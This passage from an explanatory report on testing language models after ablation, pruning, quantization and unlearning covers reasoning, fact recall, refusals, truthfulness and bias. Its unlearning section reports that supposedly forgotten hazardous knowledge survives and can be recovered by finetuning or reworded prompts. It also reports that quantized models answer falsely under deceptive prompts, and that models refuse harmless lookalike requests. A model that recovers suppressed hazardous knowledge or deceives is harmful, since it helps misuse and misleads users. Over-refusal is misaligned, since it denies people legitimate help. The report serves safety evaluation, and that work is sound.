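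Another proposal led to an experiment in which the model read a sentence that implied a concept. For example, the sentence might describe a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and the model had to name either the country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction from the early J-space layers left naming almost unchanged but made the model fail to avoid France about five times as often, so a test of naming alone would have missed the loss. Disturbing another country's direction by the same amount had a much smaller effect.

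The other reply, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, appeared on the forum LessWrong at Anthropic's request. Its author is persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a space like this, but warns that the directions only approximate it. Removing the directions takes away only part of a concept, and any error in them can disturb something else.

This affects the fourteen tests in two ways. The model may have passed one test because enough of the relevant information remained, and failed another because the ablation damaged something unrelated. In the review's example of the first problem, the author's group found directions in Qwen 3.6 27B that seemed to help the model recognise puns and poems. Removing them did little, while pushing the model the opposite way had a clear effect, though the author adds that this may simply break the model.

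The group also repeated several of the original experiments on that model. The ones on language and spelling mistakes worked, but the ones on arithmetic and poetry did not, possibly because the model is weaker or because the group made a mistake. So the evidence that sums the model doesn't write out pass through this space comes mainly from Anthropic's own models.

### What a final answer leaves out

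Most of the scores above count only whether the last line is right. This is objective and easy to check, but it ignores the rest of the answer. The model that miscalculated the eggs got zero, the same as a model that writes nonsense, although it had set up the problem correctly. That difference would matter to someone deciding whether to give the model a calculator.

A model can also get credit for a correct answer when its written steps are wrong. Suppose it writes that 32 × 6 is 182 and then that 182 × 7 is 1,344. Both statements are false, but the model gets full marks because 1,344 is the right number of eggs. This could happen if the model had seen the problem in training or had worked out the answer before writing the steps. Shrestha and colleagues sorted only wrong answers, so their figures don't show how often the pruned model gave a correct answer with incorrect steps.

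A right answer can also hide a change in how the model reached it. After the J-space ablation, Sonnet 4.5 could still solve much of GSM8K if it wrote out its working, but it had lost much of its ability to solve the same problems without writing. Testing it only with written working would miss this loss, which matters to anyone who uses the model with short answers to save money. Scoring only the final answer also leaves out the rambling that followed it in Mistral, which takes time and may confuse a program that reads the output.

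A short program can check the arithmetic in a solution by finding every equation and recalculating it. This gives the share of correct calculations alongside the share of correct answers. Judging whether the model chose the right calculations is harder and requires a human or another model. For code, a researcher can separate programs that don't run from those that run but give wrong results. After finetuning, Qwen's HumanEval+ programs were valid much more often than they were correct, so checking only that the code ran would have overstated the model's recovery.

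### A short set of tests

The tests below are small enough to run after most ablations. Each covers a failure that one of the others can miss.

| Test | Failure it detects |
|---|---|
| The same multiple-choice questions, scored by likelihood and by generation | The model can recognise an answer but not produce it |
| Simple sums, scored on the first answer token | The model can no longer calculate internally, whatever its writing is like |
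| The same sums with a written answer | The model calculates correctly but loses the answer in writing it |
| Word problems with and without written steps | The model has lost unwritten intermediate steps |
| Short programs run against tests, plus missing brackets | Broken syntax, as distinct from faulty logic |
| Summaries, with length and repetition recorded | Looping, rambling or failure to stop |
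| A sample of right and wrong solutions, checked step by step | Lucky answers, marking errors and the kind of mistake behind each failure |

The researcher should also run every test on the intact model, with the same prompts and length limits, and report the score expected from guessing beside each multiple-choice result. If accuracy holds steady on sums scored by the first token but falls on written answers, the researcher should check the format of those answers before concluding that the model can no longer do arithmetic. If both scores fall, as they did in Qwen, more lenient grading won't justify the claim that the model can still do sums.

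## Testing factual knowledge after the removal

A model can work out a sum from the numbers in the prompt, but it has to have learned the capital of Australia in training. If an ablated model answers "Sydney", the ablation may have removed the fact, or the model may still have the fact and fail to produce it for one of two reasons.

### Erased, unreachable and unspoken facts

A fact is erased if the weights no longer contain it, so the model can only guess, however the question is worded. A fact is unreachable if the weights still contain it but a particular prompt no longer retrieves it. Such a model might fail on "What is the capital of Australia?" and still complete "The Australian parliament meets in the city of" correctly. A fact is unspoken if the model can still distinguish the true statement from false ones but gives the wrong answer. Such a model would give "Canberra is the capital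 of Australia" a higher probability than the same sentence with "Sydney", but still answer "Sydney" when asked for the capital.

If a shrunken model fails to recall a fact it still stores, an engineer may be able to recover it with a better prompt, but if the fact was erased, the engineer has to supply it again. For someone trying to remove dangerous knowledge, only erasure protects against users who keep trying other prompts.

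| Test | Erased | Unreachable from this prompt | Unspoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free recall with the original wording | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Paraphrase, or the question in another language | Wrong | Right for some versions | Wrong |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Wrong | Often right | Sometimes right |
| Multiple choice, scored on the text of the answers | Chance | Often right | Right |
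| Probe on the activations | Chance | Depends on the prompt | Right |
| Brief finetuning on other facts | Chance | Often right | Often right |

The simplest way to tell an unreachable fact from an unspoken one is to ask for it in several wordings and let the model answer freely. Suppose the question is what the capital of Australia is. If the model writes "Canberra" for some wordings, the original prompt was the problem. If it writes "Sydney" every time but picks "Canberra" whenever it has to choose between the two, the fact is unspoken.

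Erasure is harder to establish, because a researcher can't try every prompt. The best evidence is a comparison with a model that never learned the fact. If no such model exists, the researcher can train the ablated model on the fact and on some invented ones, such as the capital of a made-up country. If the model needs as much training to relearn that Canberra is Australia's capital as to learn the invented capital, little of the original fact was left.

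### How each test can mislead

A free-recall test can make a surviving fact look erased if strict marking rejects "JFK" for "John F. Kennedy". It can also make a lost fact look intact. A model that has lost every capital but names each country's most famous city would still be right about France, Japan and Egypt. A test of capitals therefore needs plenty of countries like Australia and Turkey, where the most famous city is not the capital.

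Multiple choice gives credit for guessing. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest among four options, its score is

score = k + (1 − k)/4

so a score of 40 percent corresponds to knowing 20 percent of the answers. Even this can be too generous, because a model may rule out implausible options without knowing the right one. The test can err the other way if the model has to reply with a letter and the ablation has damaged its ability to match letters to answers. Comparing the probabilities of the answers themselves avoids that problem.

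Testing more paraphrases makes it more likely that the model will give the right answer by accident. If each wording has a 10 percent chance of producing the right answer by accident, ten wordings will produce it at least once in about 65 percent of cases. A researcher who counts any correct answer as proof of knowledge should also test the same ten wordings on a model that can't have learned the fact. Reversing the question ("Canberra is the capital of which country?") tests something slightly different, since a model may recall a fact in one direction but not the other.

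If the model fails when the question is asked in another language, that may mean only that the ablation damaged its ability in that language. Solved examples in the prompt show the expected answer format, which helps if the format was the problem, but they also narrow the range of guesses. For instance, "Canberra" is easier to guess after three examples whose answers are small inland cities.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations, for instance to predict whether a statement is true. The residual stream of a model with 8 billion parameters has about 4,000 entries, so a linear probe trained on 500 statements can fit even random labels. Only its score on new facts is informative, and that score can also mislead. If all the false statements in the training set pair a country with a foreign city, as in "Lima is the capital of Australia", the probe may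 learn whether the city belongs to the country. It would then classify "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true.

Even a probe that has learned the right distinction may be detecting information that the model never uses when it answers. Sharkey and colleagues list this among the field's open problems, because the variables a probe finds may correlate with the model's behaviour without causing it. To show that the model uses the information, a researcher has to change that information and see whether the answer changes.

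Finetuning meant to reveal whether a model still has a fact can teach it that fact. To avoid this, researchers can train the model on some of the missing facts and test it on others that can't be inferred from them. Australia's capital can't be inferred from Canada's, so if training on Ottawa restores the model's ability to name Canberra, the model must already have had that fact.

### Recall fails before reading

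Facts are among the first things a model loses as it shrinks. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2024) compared recall of stored facts with the use of information in the prompt. They pruned six models of up to 33 billion parameters, mainly with SparseGPT. This method sets individual weights to zero and adjusts the others to keep each layer's output close to the original. The adjustment should make the damage milder than zeroing the same weights and leaving the rest unchanged.

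In the simplest test, the model had to answer questions such as who wrote the novel *The Eagle Has Landed*. In the open-book version, the prompt included a passage that named the author, Jack Higgins. In the overriding version, the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training, and the model had to follow the passage. In other tests, the model was given examples of an invented rule for sorting inputs into classes and had to apply the rule to a new case. The table shows how many of the weights Jin and colleagues could remove before average accuracy fell by more than 5 percent of its original value.

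| Task | Source of the answer | Weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book questions | The model's weights | 30% (TriviaQA), 40% (WebQuestions) |
| Open-book questions | The prompt, and perhaps the weights | 50% (TriviaQA), 60% (NaturalQuestions) |
| Overriding questions | The prompt, against the weights | 70% |
| Sorting by a linear rule | Examples in the prompt | 60% |

A model with half its weights removed could be a reasonable choice for answering questions about a document but a poor one for answering from memory. Models that were smaller from the start showed the same difference, so it is probably not specific to pruning.

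The 70 percent figure needs care because forgetting makes the overriding task easier. Once a model has lost the stored answer, nothing competes with the passage. The sorting task is better evidence, since the model had no stored answer to forget and could still do the task after 60 percent of the weights were removed. The closed-book test also requires more writing ability than the open-book one, where the model can copy the name from the passage. Some of the early losses in closed-book accuracy may therefore come from facts that the model still stores but fails to write out.

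The same distinction applies to the layer-removal experiments on retrieving a value by its key. The value was in the prompt, so those experiments measured how well the model could read from its prompt. They provide little evidence about the facts it had stored.

### The same questions in several languages

Later work found large losses of recall in newer models and showed that perplexity can be a poor predictor of them. SparseGPT and a simpler method, Wanda, choose which weights to remove by running the model on sample text, called the calibration set. In *On the Limitations of Language-targeted Pruning*, Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked which language this text should be in if the pruned model will work in, say, Arabic. They removed half the weights from models in the Llama 3 and Aya 23 families, using calibration text in each of seven languages, and tested the pruned models in several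 languages.

Calibrating on the test language consistently gave the lowest perplexity. In Llama 3 8B pruned with SparseGPT, perplexity on Arabic text rose from 13.7 to 19.1 with Arabic calibration and to 39.8 with English calibration. Task scores were less predictable. Calibrating on the test language gave the best result in 58.3 percent of comparisons for Llama 3 and 45.8 percent for Aya 23, but in only 29.2 percent for Aya 23 pruned with Wanda.

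Choosing one of the seven languages at random would give the best result about 14 percent of the time, so matching the language helps. Matching also won 66.8 percent of comparisons against any single alternative. But in many cases the model with the lowest perplexity was not the best at the task, and in some it was the worst. The next table shows results for Llama 3 8B, pruned with SparseGPT and tested in Chinese on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test with four options.

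| Calibration language | Perplexity on Chinese text | Chinese reading score |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 14.2 | 32.9% |
| Chinese | 22.3 | 27.7% |
| Russian | 32.3 | 45.4% |
| English | 32.4 | 33.1% |

Anyone choosing by perplexity would have picked the Chinese calibration, which left the model barely above guessing.

Kurz and colleagues suspect that pruning preserves the features that dominate the calibration text, which are mostly specific to its language. Pruning may then lose subtler features that all languages share and that are needed for knowledge and reasoning. Mixing several languages in the calibration set helped on some tasks, but they found no clear rule for choosing the mixture.

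#### Closed-book answers

Kurz and colleagues tested stored knowledge with MKQA, a set of closed-book questions that are the same in every language. They scored the answers by F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B. The last column covers both pruning methods and all seven calibration languages.

| Language of the question | Intact | After pruning |
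|---|---|---|
| English | 38.6 | 18.3 to 22.4 |
| Spanish | 27.4 | 11.2 to 13.2 |
| German | 27.0 | 5.4 to 10.4 |
| Russian | 16.6 | 4.5 to 7.4 |
| Arabic | 9.1 | 0.0 to 3.9 |

Even with the best calibration text, the model lost 42 percent of its English score. Reading declined less in at least one case that allows a direct comparison. The model that Kurz and colleagues pruned with SparseGPT on Spanish text kept 72 percent of its Spanish reading score above the guessing level, and 48 percent of its Spanish closed-book score. This agrees with Jin and colleagues' finding, although the reading test was multiple-choice and the closed-book test required a written answer.

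Because the questions are the same in each language, the results also provide evidence about whether pruning erased the missing facts. The intact model scored 38.6 in English and 9.1 in Arabic, so it must have had many facts that it didn't produce when asked in Arabic. With SparseGPT, switching the calibration text from English to Arabic raised the Arabic score from 0.4 to 3.9, while the English score fell only from 22.4 to 20.8. The two pruned models had kept a similar amount of knowledge as measured in English, but the one calibrated on English could hardly use it in Arabic.

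Average scores can't show which individual facts became unreachable, so a researcher would count the questions that the model answered correctly in Arabic before the pruning, got wrong in Arabic afterwards, and still answered correctly in English.

#### A rising exam score

Llama 3 8B's closed-book score fell by about half, but its English score on MMLU rose from 31.4 to between 32.0 and 48.2, depending on the method and the calibration language. The model can't have gained knowledge by losing half its weights. The test Kurz and colleagues used probably failed to bring out most of what the intact model knew, and pruning happened to change how the model responded to it. The intact model scored only about six points above guessing, whereas Shrestha and colleagues measured a score of about 68 for Llama-3.1-8B, a closely related model, in a different set-up. A similar problem with the test may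 explain the intact model's 32.9 percent on the Chinese reading test.

A researcher who looked only at MMLU would have reported that pruning did not harm the model's knowledge. Before comparing two scores, it helps to check that the intact model does about as well as others have found.

### Rare facts

The facts in most question sets are fairly well known, so even a good score on them says little about obscure ones. Average loss is no better a guide, for the same reason that it hides any damage to a small share of tokens. Suppose an ablation erases 1,000 facts, each of which comes up once in 10 million tokens of ordinary text. If each answer takes three tokens and the loss on each token rises by 5 nats, the average loss rises by

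1,000 × 3 × 5 / 10,000,000 = 0.0015 nats

In a test text of 300,000 tokens, only about 30 of the 1,000 facts would come up at all.

Broad exams have the same weakness. If 20 of the 1,000 questions on a four-option exam concern rare facts and the model loses all of those facts, it still guesses a quarter of those questions correctly. Its score falls by 1.5 points, which is less than the standard error of a score near 50 percent. Comparing the original and ablated models question by question would make the loss easier to see, but only for facts the exam includes.

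Rare facts may also be more fragile. Wanda scores each weight by its size and by how strongly its input is active on the calibration text. Kurz and colleagues used 512 passages of 1,024 tokens for each language, so a fact that comes up once in 10 million tokens had about a one in twenty chance of appearing. Wanda would usually give a low score to a weight that mattered only for that fact. Jin and colleagues cite earlier studies, including some on image models, in which pruning harmed performance on under-represented kinds of examples without a matching change in overall accuracy. The results on image categories apply to facts only by analogy.

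The direct test is to group questions by how often their subject appears in a large collection of text and report accuracy for each group. The group with the rarest subjects should be large enough to measure on its own. If the intact model can answer only 10 percent of the questions in that group, 1,000 questions test about 100 facts that the ablation could remove.

### Facts spread over many neurons

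Removing a single neuron rarely makes a model get a fact wrong. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) switched neurons off to see how models recall facts, and usually had to change many before the model gave a wrong answer. According to a Chinese news report on the work, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), for 15 of the 18 facts tested, this took between 44 and 273 neurons, and the probability of the right answer fell gradually as more were removed.

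A failed single-neuron ablation therefore doesn't show that the neuron has no part in the fact. Suppose "Canberra" leads "Sydney" by 5 logits and 100 neurons each add 0.1 to that lead. If the model chooses only between these two answers, removing one neuron lowers the probability of "Canberra" from 99.33 to 99.26 percent. The answer doesn't change until more than 50 neurons are gone. A researcher who removed the neurons one at a time and checked only the answer would conclude that none of the hundred was involved. Measuring the lead in logits would show a small contribution from each of them. (The example assumes that the contributions simply add up. In a real model, backup components can hide part of the effect.)

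The fact was spread across several neurons, but the ones Shone and Dunlap identified generally stood for concepts related to it, so a person could still interpret them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the model towards the word "John" in two unrelated cases, when the subject is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the fourth Gospel's author. Shone and Dunlap describe this as one concept written in two contexts. They found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of sampled cases or fewer. Removing the "John" neuron to weaken recall of the password tool could also weaken recall of the Gospel's author, and a test set of only computing questions wouldn't reveal the second effect.

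A wrong answer can also show what the model still knows. According to 凤凰网, when the researchers intervened on the neurons involved in recalling that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges instead. Exact-match scoring treats that answer as a complete failure, although the model evidently still knew that the author was a famous Latin American writer. Follow-up questions about the author's region, language and period would show how much of the fact survived.

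### Models trained to forget

Unlearning means trying to make a trained model forget a subject while preserving its other abilities. Most unlearning methods finetune the model instead of removing a component, but they raise the same question of what a wrong answer means. The usual test is a multiple-choice exam on the hazardous subject, and a score near chance counts as success.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that others had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge. 凤凰网 reports that some of the models scored close to 25 percent when they had to choose a letter from A to D. Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the answers themselves. Of the 23 models, 14 still ranked the right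 answer first on most of the questions they could answer before the unlearning.

A model that had lost the facts and had no other way to identify the right answer would rank it first about a quarter of the time, so for those 14 models the result is strong evidence that something survived. How much survived is less clear, because the researchers counted only questions that the original model had answered correctly, and it may have got some of those right by ruling out implausible options. A model that never learned the subject might do well on the same questions. The other nine models didn't pass this test, but that alone doesn't prove that their knowledge is gone.

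The internal evidence supported the same conclusion. Shone and Dunlap compared neurons in the altered models with the same neurons in the originals. They describe some of the unlearning as working like a backdoor, in which text about the forbidden subject disrupts the model's processing. According to 凤凰网, with other methods the right answer seems to form in the middle of the model and is suppressed shortly before the output. The facts are therefore unspoken, in the sense used above.

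The Borges example suggests that once a model has lost the fact of who wrote a novel, it should give the correct name no more probability than the names of other writers who fit the information it retains. If the model writes something else but still gives García Márquez a much higher probability than any comparable novelist, it has retained the fact.

Other tests also suggest that a low exam score is weak evidence of forgetting. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger finetuned unlearned models on some of the supposedly deleted facts, then tested them on others that could not be inferred from those. Accuracy returned to 88 percent of its level before the unlearning, according to 凤凰网. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025), which proposes a more robust method, describes all existing unlearning techniques as easy to reverse through finetuning, examples in the prompt or unusual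 inputs.

Changing the questions can reveal knowledge that standard tests miss. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled Microsoft Research study in which standard tests suggested that models had forgotten specific information, but altered questions and strategic prompts suggested that they had not. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports that the information was recovered in up to 84.3 percent of tests. Because this is the highest rate, it shows how badly a standard test can fail but doesn't show how often such failures occur.

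*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) used a sparse autoencoder to find features linked to hazardous biology in two small Gemma models, and tested the models on 1,273 multiple-choice questions. Ablating the features by setting them to zero was ineffective, according to the abstract published by MATS, a research training programme. Unlearning required setting them to negative values, which had side effects at least as large as those of an existing finetuning method. A negative value puts an opposing signal into the model, so a wrong answer could come from suppressed knowledge as easily as from lost knowledge.

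Anthropic has tried to avoid the problem by deciding before training where a model will store such knowledge. Its method, GRAM, developed with the company AE Studio, adds a separate group of neurons to every layer for each category of dual-use knowledge, meaning knowledge with both beneficial and harmful uses. Training on text from one of those categories changes only that category's neurons, which a developer can later remove. The results are preliminary, and Anthropic has not used the method in its production models. GRAM is meant to match the results of training many models, each with some of the data filtered out, so a filtered model is the natural standard for testing it. If the knowledge is gone, the model without those neurons should do no better than the filtered one on any of the tests above, and should need about as much finetuning to learn the subject.

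## Testing refusals, truthfulness and fairness after the removal

Developers usually leave hazardous knowledge in a chat model and train the model to refuse requests for it. An ablation that damages these refusals but leaves the knowledge intact can therefore make the model more dangerous. This damage is easy to miss because exams such as MMLU don't test refusal, and ordinary text contains so few harmful requests that the model's loss barely changes. Developers also teach refusal in a short stage of training after the model has learned to predict text, so a model could lose much of what it learned in that stage and still predict web pages as well as before.

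The choice between refusing and answering can depend on a single token. Suppose a model always picks the more probable of two opening words, "Sorry" and "Sure", and an ablation lowers the probability of "Sorry" from 55 to 45 percent. The model now answers instead of refusing. But the loss on the original 200-token refusal rises only on the first token, by 0.2 nats, which is an average of 0.001 nats per token.

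Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, measured a similar mismatch after moving the weights of Llama-3.2-3B halfway towards their 4-bit values. The loss on harmless replies rose by 0.005 nats per token, which is probably too little to stand out in a perplexity check, but compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests worded to get around refusals) fell by 5.8 percentage points. The loss couldn't have shown that the model had become more cautious rather than less.

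### How safety changes under compression

Most of the evidence comes from quantization and from pruning individual weights. It shows that safety and other abilities can change separately, but not how often they do after a given ablation.

Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Compressed Trust*, scored compressed versions of Llama 2 13B Chat on eight aspects of trustworthiness, each from 0 to 100, where higher is better. Storing the weights with 4 bits lowered no score by more than 5 points. With the rounding method GPTQ, the score for recognising immoral actions rose from 54.1 to 76.3. At 3 bits, however, GPTQ lowered the MMLU score by about 8 points and the toxicity score by about 50. The 3-bit model responded to 80 percent of the toxicity prompts, while versions with more bits responded to between 10 and 60 percent.

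Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, looked for compressed models that would pass a text-quality check despite being less safe. Of 45 quantized versions of six models, nine kept their quality score within 2 points of the original, or improved it, while their refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The table shows five of the nine. BERTScore measures how close a text's meaning is to that of a reference text.

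| Model | Method | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 points | −68.2 points |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |

Seven of the nine came from 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ, which accounted for only 11 of the 45 versions. Another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, changed the judged refusal rate by less than 3 points in all six models, so the number of bits is a poor guide to safety.

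The best quantization method also depends on the model. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) tested 4-bit models on 1,067 open-ended safety questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, QUIK left the share of safe replies unchanged, while AWQ lowered it by 3.6 points. In Mistral 7B, QUIK lowered it by 8.4 points and AWQ by 1.7. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tests compression of the intermediate results that a model stores while processing and generating text. Across eleven models, it reports sudden losses of safety that perplexity did not detect. The losses began at 6 bits in Qwen but not until 2 bits in Gemma.

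In the study closest to an ablation, *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) deleted two to seven whole layers from four models of 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. The intact models refused 66 to 97 percent of 100 unsafe requests, and the pruned models refused 29 to 51 percent. Mathematics scores also fell almost to zero in all four, so the loss was not limited to safety.

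### Harmful requests and their harmless lookalikes

A model can refuse more harmful requests because it refuses more of everything. To detect this, *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) uses 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, and 200 unsafe counterparts that differ from them as little as possible. For example, a model should explain how to kill a Python process but not how to kill a person. *XSTest* marks partial refusals separately, because some models refuse and then answer anyway. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) has 580 prompts and marks the words in each that might trigger a refusal.

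Kaya's 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B would have looked safer than the original if the test had included no harmless requests. It complied with 34.8 percent of 400 jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0 percent. But its refusal rate on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak rose by 5.7 percentage points, while its refusal rate on plain safe questions hardly changed. The model seems to have become more likely to refuse requests in that style, whether or not they were harmful. Kaya treats the comparison on harmless requests as exploratory.

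Combining the two refusal rates into one score can hide a large change. Intact Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97 percent of unsafe prompts and 51 percent of harmless ones. Dhoka and colleagues deleted seven of its layers and then finetuned one version without any safety examples. That version refused 50 percent of the unsafe prompts and 6 percent of the harmless ones. If the score is the average of refusal on unsafe prompts and compliance on harmless ones, it falls only from 73 to 72 percent, even though the model refused about half as many unsafe prompts. Refusing every prompt and refusing none would both score 50 percent on this measure.

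A researcher also cannot estimate how often a model complies with harmful requests from how often it refuses harmless ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation between the two rates across 21 models (−0.03). One model, Airavata, refused 40.7 percent of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7 percent of harmful ones.

### When a broken model counts as safe

Suppose a researcher sends 100 harmful requests to a model before and after an ablation. If the test counts every reply except a harmful answer as safe, damage to the model's writing can hide damage to its refusals, because a model that can't write a sentence can't explain how to make a bomb.

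| Reply | Intact model | Ablated model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 95 | 60 |
| Incoherent text | 0 | 30 |
| Harmful answer | 5 | 10 |

The share of requests that the model did not comply with falls only from 95 to 90 percent. But among coherent replies, refusals fall from 95 percent to 86 percent (60 out of 70), and the number of harmful answers doubles. A program that only searches for refusal phrases would instead overstate the fall, reporting a drop from 95 to 60 percent, because it would count the 30 incoherent replies as compliance.

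The 86 percent could also mislead, because the 70 requests that received a coherent reply may not be typical of the 100. The fairest comparison is with the intact model's replies to the same 70 requests. If someone later finetunes the model until it writes well again, some or all of the 30 incoherent replies could become harmful answers. If its other replies stay the same, it could give anywhere from 10 to 40 harmful answers in total.

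Damaging a model can improve its toxicity score. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) pruned Llama 2 13B by deleting its smallest weights. As they deleted more, the toxicity score of its text dropped close to zero, because the classifier found nothing toxic in output that was no longer language. Refusing too often can similarly make a model look fairer than it is. Hong and colleagues' 8-bit model appeared to treat men and women more equally when predicting incomes, but it had declined to answer more than half of the questions, and the scoring counted each refusal as a negative prediction.

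Kharinaev and colleagues avoided the problem by giving incoherent replies their own category. Five language experts sorted the replies of Llama 3.1 8B and two compressed versions of it.

| Version | Safe | Unsafe | Ambiguous | Gibberish or repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 90.6% | 7.4% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| 4-bit (QUIK) | 90.8% | 7.8% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 2-bit (QUIP#) | 78.8% | 13.5% | 1.4% | 6.3% |

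The 4-bit version showed little decline. In the 2-bit version, unsafe replies nearly doubled and the share of safe replies fell by 12 points. If every reply that was not unsafe had been counted as safe, the measured fall would have been only 6 points.

A coherent and willing answer may still be useless to the person asking. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) therefore scores willingness and capability separately, and reports that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training tend to make its answers less capable. After an ablation, a researcher can check for lost ability by asking harmless questions on the same subject, such as ordinary chemistry questions alongside requests for help with poisons. If the model gives fewer useful answers to both, it has probably become less able rather than more careful. This loss of ability is weak protection against misuse, since the knowledge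 may only be hidden.

### Truthfulness and stereotypes

TruthfulQA, a common test of truthfulness, has 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. A model could avoid every falsehood by writing nonsense or always saying it doesn't know, so Xu and colleagues required answers to be informative as well as true. They used several methods to remove half the weights of Tülu 2, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, and tested each resulting model.

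| Pruning method | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Toxic continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7 | 48.8 | 0.10% |
| SparseGPT | 57.5 | 39.6 | 0.07% |
| Wanda | 41.9 | 36.7 | 0.05% |
| Smallest weights | 30.5 | 31.1 | 0.27% |

With SparseGPT, truthfulness held steady while the MMLU score fell by 9 points. With Wanda, truthfulness fell by 16 points but toxic continuations became rarer, so a researcher who measured only toxicity would have reported an improvement.

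Multiple-choice scores can mislead here, as they did for reasoning. Kharinaev and colleagues tested a copy of Llama altered to refuse less often. It scored 73.9 percent on a multiple-choice safety exam, the same as the original, but the experts marked 37 percent of its written replies as unsafe. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) similarly reports that quantized models still represented the truth internally but gave false answers when the prompt encouraged deception. A test of truthfulness should therefore include free-form answers and some misleading prompts.

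For stereotypes, many researchers use BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. Some questions leave out the information needed to answer, so the right choice is "unknown". The bias score that Xu and colleagues used for these questions is

bias = stereotyped answers / all answers

A model that guesses among the three options scores 33 percent, so a low score can come from confusion rather than prejudice. Counting the answers that go against the stereotype, as well as those that follow it, helps distinguish the two. Suppose an intact model answers "unknown" 90 times out of 100 and gives 5 stereotyped answers and 5 of the opposite kind. If it gives 20 of each after an ablation, it is probably guessing more. If it gives 35 stereotyped answers and 5 of the opposite kind, it has started to favour the stereotype.

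*Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) reports that, at 3 bits, between 6 and 21 percent of the BBQ items that had shown no bias became biased, and that models chose "unknown" 17.4 percent less often. Items that start with no bias can't become less biased, so the first figure should be reported alongside a count of items that did. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) counted changes in both directions and found that, across all the quantized models combined, answers shifted toward bias about as often as away from it. Most of the changes were in answers the model had been uncertain about.

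That balance was less even for particular models and social groups. When Xu and colleagues stored Llama 2 13B with 8 bits, its bias score rose by 9.4 for age and fell by 1.2 for combinations of race and gender. Researchers should therefore report results by group. *Decomposed Trust* approximated models' weight matrices with smaller ones and found that fairness declined while another safety measure, resistance to adversarial inputs, generally improved.

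### Can an automated judge read damaged text?

Few researchers can read thousands of replies, so most rely on a phrase search or on another language model, called a judge. Dhoka and colleagues' program counted a reply as a refusal if its first 300 characters contained one of 27 phrases. Its labels matched human labels on 92 percent of 240 replies, but only after the researchers fixed a bug that had made it miss refusals containing a curly apostrophe. The program didn't distinguish between harmful, harmless and gibberish replies among those it didn't count as refusals.

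Judges often do well in validation studies. Kharinaev and colleagues' judge agreed with their experts on 92 percent of replies. Kadadekar had a second judge relabel 11,470 items, and it agreed with the first on 89.9 percent. The second judge also confirmed every case in which refusals had fallen while the quality score stayed stable.

But two judges can make the same mistake. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares several judges with 6,642 human labels on replies to adversarial prompts and finds that the judges often perform close to chance. On some kinds of request, they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. The sample included no ablated models, and it contained only replies that another judge had labelled harmful, so it left out the obvious refusals that judges get right. The result is still a warning for ablation studies, because damaging a model can produce distorted text, as attacks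 can.

Kaya's judge was less reliable on unfinished replies. In one test, it labeled 21.1 percent of a model's replies harmful, while Kaya, the only human labeler, labeled 38.3 percent harmful. Their labels differed on 27.9 percent of the replies that had reached the length limit and on 12.9 percent of the others. An ablated model that rambles will reach the limit more often than the intact one, so the judge may make more mistakes on its replies.

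A judge whose error rate differs between the intact and ablated models can hide a real change. In the invented example, harmful answers doubled from 5 to 10. If the judge missed one in ten of the intact model's harmful answers but half of the ablated model's, it would report 4.5 and 5 instead.

Researchers can guard against this by having people label a random sample of each model's replies, including ones the judge rated safe, without knowing which model wrote them. It also helps to ask the judge separately whether a reply is coherent, whether it refuses, and whether it contains useful harmful information, instead of asking one broad question. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that the choice of evaluator can change a study's conclusion, and that the best evaluators divided the judgement into parts in this way.

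### What a safety change shows about location

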